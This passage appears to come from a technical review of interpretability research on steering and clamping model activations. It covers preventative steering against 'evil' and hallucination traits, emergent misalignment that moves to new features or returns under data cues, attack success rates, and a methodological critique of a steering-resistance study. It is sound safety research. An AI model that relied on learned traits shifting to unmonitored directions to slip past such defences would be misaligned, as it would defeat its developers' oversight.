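Papers also disagree about whether massive activations occur in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Each attention head in these models has a learned score that absorbs attention but no learned value to go with it. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations are gone from gpt-oss. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that the first token still attracts attention, particularly in the middle layers, and suggests that the model still relies on massive activations there because the learned score can't supply a constant vector. Measuring the largest activation at the first token, layer by layer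 on the same inputs, would settle whether massive activations remain.

Even if a network trained without massive activations matches the original on ordinary text, it might be easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations appear late in training, at about the time when networks become harder to fool in this way. They argue that large activations keep neurons away from the thresholds where their response changes.

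### Preventative steering

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, in which a researcher adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The direction is usually a persona vector, the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that show its opposite. The aim is to keep the network from learning to produce what the vector already supplies, as in the "add 3" row of the table.

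Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but made it hallucinate more. Adding a hallucination vector in all layers during training (preventative steering) returned hallucination to its original level, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. When they instead subtracted the vector at inference to get the same reduction, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering preserved the model's MMLU score, while steering at inference tended to lower it.

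In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on "evil" answers, then had another model score its responses from 0 to 100 for evil. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with an evil vector added at layer 20. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left 98% of the trait in place, and adding a sycophancy vector left 95%.

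The internal measurements match the "add 5" row of the table. The training signal pushed activations towards evil without the vector and away from it with the vector. Once the vector was removed after training, the activations were 7.0 units further from evil than in the original model, whereas ordinary training had moved them 5.7 units towards it. The method also worked on a model that was already evil, lowering its score by 61 points compared with further training without the vector.

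The reversed signal explains only part of the protection. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector without steering the activations, the model became about as evil as it did without the deletion (89.6, compared with 90.0). Changes along other directions were evidently enough to learn the trait. When they deleted the same part of the gradient during preventative steering, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, which is still well below 89.6.

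Preventative steering also interferes with other learning. The researchers wrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time after ordinary training and 50.8% after preventative steering. Stronger steering blocked the evil answers almost completely, but it blocked the capitals too.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found a side effect that the usual capability tests miss. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers, with and without a hallucination vector in one layer, and then tried to elicit harmful responses. At the highest steering strength, these attacks succeeded much less often, although the models still hallucinated heavily:

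| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. Training on the hallucination data itself seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. With a sycophancy vector, the changes were small, and scores on different safety tests moved in opposite directions. Each result comes from a single run, but the drops in the table are too large to dismiss easily. The weak effect on hallucination contrasts with the earlier success on new facts. The training data differed, and Chen and Arditi steered every layer instead of one.

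### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes unwanted directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Researchers have applied this kind of method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that concept ablation fine-tuning balances safety and task learning better than stopping training early, but requires interpretability work on each model.

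*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a closely related experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf, its author, had the model read identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and took a small set of directions from the main differences between the activations. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give bad advice in one area and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to other questions.

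| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed from activations during training | 0.0% |
| Equal number of random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| Persona directions removed from the weight gradient only | 26.6% |

Removing the directions only after training, while the model generated its answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, so the directions matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it. The result for the weight gradient resembles the one for evil answers, where deleting part of the activation gradient had hardly any effect. In both cases, changing the activations during training reduced the unwanted behaviour much more than blocking the training signal alone.

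The drawback was that the model didn't learn to give the narrow bad advice either. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so we can't use it to tell whether the model failed to learn the task or just learned nothing harmful.

The paper also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. One would expect this increase from the "subtract 3" row, but the experiment used one seed per condition.

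A penalty is gentler than a clamp. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment when steered. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they compared each feature's activation z with its value z₀ in the original model. For features that rise with misalignment, they added a multiple of

max(0, z − z₀)²

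to the loss, and they did the reverse for features that fall. The penalty discourages only changes in the harmful direction and still passes a gradient.

Misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty, and the model learned to give bad financial advice about as well as without the penalty. A penalty 100 times larger reduced misalignment to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Penalising random features didn't achieve the same reduction, so the choice of features mattered.

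### Features that move instead of vanishing

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations. The SAE might no longer describe the model properly, the layers after the penalty might have learned a way around it, or the penalised layer might be carrying the same information along other directions.

The SAE still reconstructed the activations well. This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because a feature can change its role without making reconstruction worse. Misalignment still returned when all later layers were frozen, so its return didn't depend on changes in those layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as each word was generated eliminated the misalignment, so the information behind it was already present at that layer.

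The researchers then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment. When they penalised both the old and new features in a fresh run, misalignment stayed lower. This is the most direct evidence that a function can move to other directions during training. However, the search used the original SAE and did not compare everything the two models had learned.

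A behaviour can also survive in contexts that the evaluation leaves out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three other defences: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. These often removed misalignment on standard questions, but it came back when prompts contained cues from the bad data. The study didn't test clamps, so we don't know whether they leave the same weakness.

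### Confounds peculiar to training

A training-time clamp can seem to have changed what a network learned when it has only changed how fast or how well the network learned. Each alternative has its own test:

| Alternative explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Lower effective learning rate: the clamp weakens the training signal | Train without the clamp at a lower learning rate, chosen to match the clamped run's progress on the task |
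| Less capacity: the clamp takes away room the network needs | Remove random directions that carry the same share of the activations' variance, and train on a harmless task under the original clamp |
| Different loss after the same number of steps | Lift the clamp at each checkpoint and compare models with equal task loss, then keep training |
| Seed variation | Train several pairs that share initial weights and data order, and report every pair |
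| A feature has moved | Search the new model for features with the same effect, then block those too |
| The behaviour depends on a cue | Test prompts that resemble the training data in topic, format and system prompt |

Slower learning is a serious alternative explanation when a clamp reduces emergent misalignment, because the misalignment appears late. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models had on average learned 93% of the narrow task before it appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this point came at step 8 of 40. A clamp that only delayed training could therefore leave a model with nearly all of the skill and none of the misalignment, and be mistaken for one that specifically blocks misalignment.

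A higher loss alone doesn't explain why preventative steering works. Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector raised the initial loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.97, but a random vector raised it to 3.94 and gave almost no protection. The loss of capitals still suggests that part of the protection comes from weaker learning in general. The persona experiment also didn't fully control for capacity, because it used the same number of random directions as persona directions but didn't match how much of the activation they carried.

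Results from a few seeds can mislead even when they all agree. The closed gate beat SwiGLU in all three pairs at 9 million parameters and lost in all three at 30 million. If the gates were equally good, one of them would still win all three pairs 25% of the time, but would win all of six pairs only about 3% of the time.

None of these studies compared the full set of features in a clamped model with that of an unclamped one. A researcher could do this by training SAEs on both models and testing whether ablating matched features has the same effect. The comparison needs a baseline from pairs of unclamped models trained from different seeds, because even SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, as they did in Li's experiments with image networks.

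## A published experiment checked control by control

When researchers steer a language model towards an irrelevant topic, the model sometimes breaks off its answer, generates an acknowledgement of its mistake and returns to the question. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They clamped 26 SAE features to zero to test whether those features help produce it. Their study has more controls than most, but several other explanations remain possible.

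### Design and main results

The researchers tested two Llama 3 models and three Gemma 2 models on 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. They added the decoder direction of an SAE feature unrelated to the question at every token of the answer. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The answer began with standing and sitting positions, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and continued with a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

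Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the answers. It counted a new attempt only where an answer explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question without straying to the steered topic. The two attempts in the example scored 0 and 75. An answer counted as a successful correction if it contained more than one attempt and improved on the first.

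The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 on average, because weak steering leaves nothing to correct and very strong steering produces gibberish. Most first attempts were either on topic or completely derailed, so with a mean of 30, about a third of the answers probably needed no correction.

In Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers contained more than one attempt, and 3.8% were successful corrections. In each of the other four models, successful corrections made up less than 1% of answers. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unknown because the models differ in both training and size.

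Without steering, the judge found no repeated attempts in 7,892 trials. Even if only a fifth of these trials came from Llama-3.3-70B, a true rate of 0.2% would very probably have produced at least one repeated attempt. So the models don't restart out of habit. But the unsteered answers scored about 91 on average and contained little to correct, so this baseline can't show whether the models react to the steering itself or to bad text.

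The behaviour doesn't depend on SAE directions either. The researchers steered with 62 vectors made from the activations that Wikipedia article titles produce, and 3.6% of 278 answers were successful corrections (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

### Does the model react to its own text?

The main rival explanation is that the model responds to the off-topic text it has already written rather than to the steering itself. A correction is a likely continuation of such text.

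To test this, McKenzie and colleagues started new answers with the openings of steered answers that had gone off topic, a technique called prefilling, and let the model continue without steering. The model corrected itself in 7.0% of cases after 500 characters of off-topic text and in 11.3% to 13.5% after longer openings. About 95% of these corrections improved the answer. With steering and no prefilling, the model corrected itself on the same prompts in 2–3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

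The 2–3% figure is too low for a fair comparison because the researchers needed prompts that had led to long off-topic answers, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early. The prefilled model restarted about as often as the model in the main experiment (7.4%), or up to twice as often.

Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause restarts, so a restart is not evidence that the model monitors its internal state. Steering may also trigger restarts directly. In a different task, where models report whether someone has injected a concept into their activations, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found similar detection rates whether the steering continued during the answer or was applied only to the prompt.

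Prefilling may also have an effect of its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models can tell inserted text from their own, an ability that could undermine studies that rely on prefilling. In the steering experiment, the inserted text came from the same model, but steering had made it unlike anything the model normally writes. A cleaner test would give a steered model an on-topic opening and count restarts before the first off-topic word, because those restarts couldn't be a response to off-topic text.

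The second control concerns what happens after the restart. The steering is still active, yet the answer often stays on topic, perhaps because the recent text is now on topic. For 447 episodes of self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues compared three steered conditions, using a simpler relevance score:

| Text under steering | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with no inserted text | 8.7 |
| Continuation after an on-topic opening, as long as the text that followed the correction | 30.4 |
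| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that on-topic context explains roughly half of the recovery. They suggest that, for the rest, the wording of the correction may provide better context, the restart may engage other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the steering itself as information about what to suppress.

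Selection could explain some of it too. The study defines an episode of steering resistance as one in which the model improved on its first attempt. If all 447 episodes meet that definition, the third condition contains only successes, while the other two contain continuations regardless of success. Suppose 30% of steered continuations score 100 and the rest score 0, whatever text comes before. The mean score is then 30 across all continuations but 100 across the successful ones. To avoid this, a researcher could take every restart, truncate the text just after the restart phrase and generate several new continuations under steering.

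The sampling settings are another possible explanation. The researchers used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared in the prompt or the generated text, according to vLLM's *sampling_params* documentation. The usual penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a logit of 20 falls to 18.2 and the token's odds fall about sixfold. After a real correction, the earlier text contains many words about the steered topic, and the penalty makes those words less likely. After an inserted on-topic opening, it makes words about the question less likely instead. This difference could help the model stay on topic in the third condition even if the correction itself had no effect. Repeating the comparison without the penalty would show whether the penalty explains the result.

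### Clamping 26 features to zero

To find features that might drive self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues took one unsteered answer to each of the 38 questions and shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the wrong question. A search tool found 26 features whose activation differed between matched and mismatched pairs. The researchers then clamped these features to zero during steering.

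As a control, they did the same with three sets of 26 random features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active on unsteered text.

| Measure | No clamp | 26 chosen features at zero | Random features at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 4,877 | 4,875 | 14,450 |
| Mean score of first attempts | 26.3 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| Answers with repeated attempts | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Successful corrections | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

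About half of the repeated attempts succeeded with or without the clamp, so the clamp made restarts rarer without making them less effective.

If the trials were independent, the standard error of the fall in successful corrections would be

√(0.038 × 0.962/4,877 + 0.028 × 0.972/4,875) = 0.0036.

The fall is therefore 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. For repeated attempts it is 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.9.

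But each question appears in about 128 trials per condition, and many trials also share a steering feature. Answers to the same question tend to give similar results, so 128 of them carry less information than answers to 128 different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions could triple a standard error. For the same reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* never counts generations as independent. One of its measurements had 5,200 generations but only eight distinct units.

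The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives as

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, each prompt had 20 answers with a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. With 128 trials per question, even a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 2.27. The interval for the fall in successful corrections would then run from −0.1 to 2.1 points.

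That correction is too harsh here, because the same questions appear with and without the clamp. A question that tends to produce restarts raises both rates, so its effect cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* treats its comparisons between models this way, since every model answered every prompt. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the clamp's effect between questions. If that effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across the 38 questions, the interval for successful corrections is 0.2 to 1.8. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it is −0.2 to 2.2, and the interval for repeated attempts is 0.5 to 3.3. Variation between steering features could widen these intervals further. The fall in repeated attempts is therefore fairly secure, but confirming the fall in successful corrections would require figures for each question, which the paper doesn't give.

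The researchers also repeated the experiment on 20 new questions from subjects such as biology and history. They split the 26 features into 18 that were more active on mismatched answers and 8 that were less active on them.

| Condition | Trials | Repeated attempts | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 18 features at zero | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 8 features at zero | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
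| All 26 at zero | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The paper describes the fall in successful corrections as 30–45%, but its table gives 24% for all 26 features. That is a drop from 12 corrections to 9, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. All three clamps changed the number of corrections in the expected direction, but they share one baseline, so if it was high by chance, all three would look effective. The behaviour clearly occurs on new questions, but the evidence that the clamp works on them is weak.

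### Norm: not reported

The paper doesn't report how much the steering or the zero clamp changed the length of the activation vectors, but the published activations allow a rough estimate for the clamp. On mismatched answers, the mean activations of the 26 features add up to about 0.31. McKenzie and colleagues give the steering strength in the body-positions example as 9.4 on their project page. If both numbers are on the same scale and the decoder directions are about equally long, the clamp removes on average no more than a thirtieth of what the steering adds. Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain the clamp's effect, unless the features are very active at a few important tokens.

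Averages can hide such peaks. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that an edit removing three features from Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.4% of the residual norm but reached 11% on some tokens. McKenzie and colleagues could also report the average and peak sizes of their edit, repeat the clamp with the normalisation divisors frozen, and run a norm-only control.

The random sets could also match the chosen set more closely. Two sets of features with similar activations can remove vectors of different lengths, because the feature directions within each set may reinforce or partly cancel each other. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) solves this by adding random features to the control set until their combined vector is about as long as the one removed in the main experiment.

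### Naturalness: not reported

Zero is an ordinary value for these features. Goodfire, which trained the SAE, reports that about 121 features are active at a time, out of more than 60,000 judging by the feature numbers in the study. The steering is the larger concern because it pushes the model into an unusual state throughout the answer, and the clamp acts within that state. The 26 features may affect restarts in that state without contributing to ordinary self-correction.

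A distance check at the clamped layer might not detect this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, which let them tell when an edit produced the right answer by the wrong route. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures ranked a misleading success as less natural than a genuine one in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

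Liu and Chen had more success with a test further downstream. They recorded the range of values each later neuron took in natural runs that gave the same answer. They then held the neurons within those ranges during the edited run and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this test ranked wrong-route successes higher in 82% to 100% of comparisons. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

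Such a test needs natural examples of self-correction, which the prefilled runs produced and the unsteered baseline did not. The prefilled runs also allow a simpler experiment, clamping the 26 features to zero while the unsteered model continues an off-topic opening. If restarts fall by about a quarter, as they did under steering, the features contribute to self-correction without any steering. If restarts don't fall, the original result may be specific to the steered state.

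### Compensation: not reported

With all 26 features clamped to zero, three quarters of the repeated attempts remained. Other features may produce most of them, or later components may have offset the clamp, as the counterweights did in the true-or-false task. On the new questions, clamping all 26 features reduced successful corrections by 1.2 points, less than the 3.8 expected if the effects of the two groups added up. The features may therefore interact, but with only 7 to 12 successes per condition, the difference could easily be noise.

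A better measurement would use fixed text. A researcher could take steered answers up to the word before the restart, clamp the features to several values between their original activation and zero, and record the logit of "Wait" at the next position. Comparing the direct and total effects on that logit would show how much later components restore it, and freezing those components would confirm the result. The measurement would also be more precise because, as Miller points out, next-token probabilities remove the randomness of sampling.

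### Specificity: partly tested

The random sets are good evidence that removing just any 26 features doesn't reduce restarts. Removing them also raised first-attempt scores about as much as removing the chosen features did, so slightly better first attempts can't explain the fall in restarts. But with only three random sets, the chosen set would have the lowest restart rate of the four a quarter of the time by chance, so the experiment needs more random sets.

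Another weakness is that the researchers matched the random features to the chosen ones by their activity on unsteered text, but the chosen features become more active when an answer goes off topic. In 146 episodes of self-correction, their mean activation was 4.4 times as high in the off-topic part as in answers that were right the first time. The random features may not rise in this way, and if they don't, clamping them removes much less activation during the off-topic part. The random features should be as active as the chosen ones on the steered, off-topic text.

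It is also unclear what the 26 features represent. McKenzie and colleagues at first called them off-topic detectors, but only 14 of the 26 were significantly more active on mismatched answers. Their labels range from "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" to "Document structure and formatting tokens". In the revised paper, the researchers call the features "self-correction-associated" and do not claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit.

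Goodfire trained the SAE on layer 50, but the researchers steered at layer 33 because the results there were better. Their formulas use the same layer index for steering and clamping. If the clamp also acted at layer 33, the encoder received activations from a layer it wasn't trained on, and the coefficients the clamp removed may not correspond to the labelled features. The mismatch doesn't affect the finding that the model corrects itself, because the Wikipedia vectors came from the steering layer. Training an SAE on layer 33 and repeating the search and the clamp would show whether the mismatch affects the claim about the features.

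### Measurement: partly tested

Four other language models regraded 1,000 answers. They agreed with one another and with the original judge in 90% to 96% of cases on whether an answer contained several attempts, and all five judges ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest. This is convincing evidence for the comparison between models, but weaker evidence for the effect of the clamp, which changed only about 2% of answers.

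The judge also counts only explicit restarts. If the clamp removed phrases such as "wait, that's not right" but the answers still drifted back to the question, the rate of repeated attempts would fall as it did. The first-attempt scores can't rule this out, because if 1% of answers recovered silently and gained 50 points each, the mean would rise by only 0.5. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for silent recovery, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to answers that this judge had rated 8 or more out of 10.

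The fine-tuning results are another reason not to equate restarts with recovery. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, restarts became more common, but the share that succeeded stayed about the same. Human raters could test whether the clamp affects recovery by scoring the relevance of every answer's final paragraph, whether or not it contains a restart, without knowing which answers came from clamped runs.

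### A table for judging a clamping study

Wu and colleagues turned the corrections from their study of 17 models into a protocol for checking claims about steering. Claims about clamping need further checks because later components can hide the clamp's effect and the generated text can have an effect of its own.

| Rival explanation | Control | Supports the claim | Defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
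| Chance | Compute the effect for each prompt, then an interval across prompts | The interval excludes zero | The interval includes zero |
| Selection on the test data | New prompts, with all settings fixed in advance | An effect of similar size | The effect disappears |
| The model reacts to its own text | The same text with and without the clamp | The internal change or next-token effect remains | The text alone produces the whole effect |
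| Change in norm | Frozen divisor, norm-only run and norm-matched features | The effect survives and the controls do little | The effect disappears or the controls reproduce it |
| Unnatural state | Smaller clamps, and later neurons held within their natural ranges | The effect persists | The effect needs extreme values or out-of-range neurons |
| Compensation, where a clamp seems to do little | Freeze later components and clamp possible backups too | Damage stays small, so the feature matters little | Damage grows, so the feature did matter |
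| Any active feature would do | At least 19 features or sets, matched on the text used in the test | The chosen feature lies outside their range | It lies within their range |
| The feature is an artefact of one SAE | A second SAE trained on the same layer | A matching feature has the same effect | No matching feature does |
| The score misses the behaviour | Blind human ratings of the whole output | The ratings change as the score does | Only the counted phrases change |
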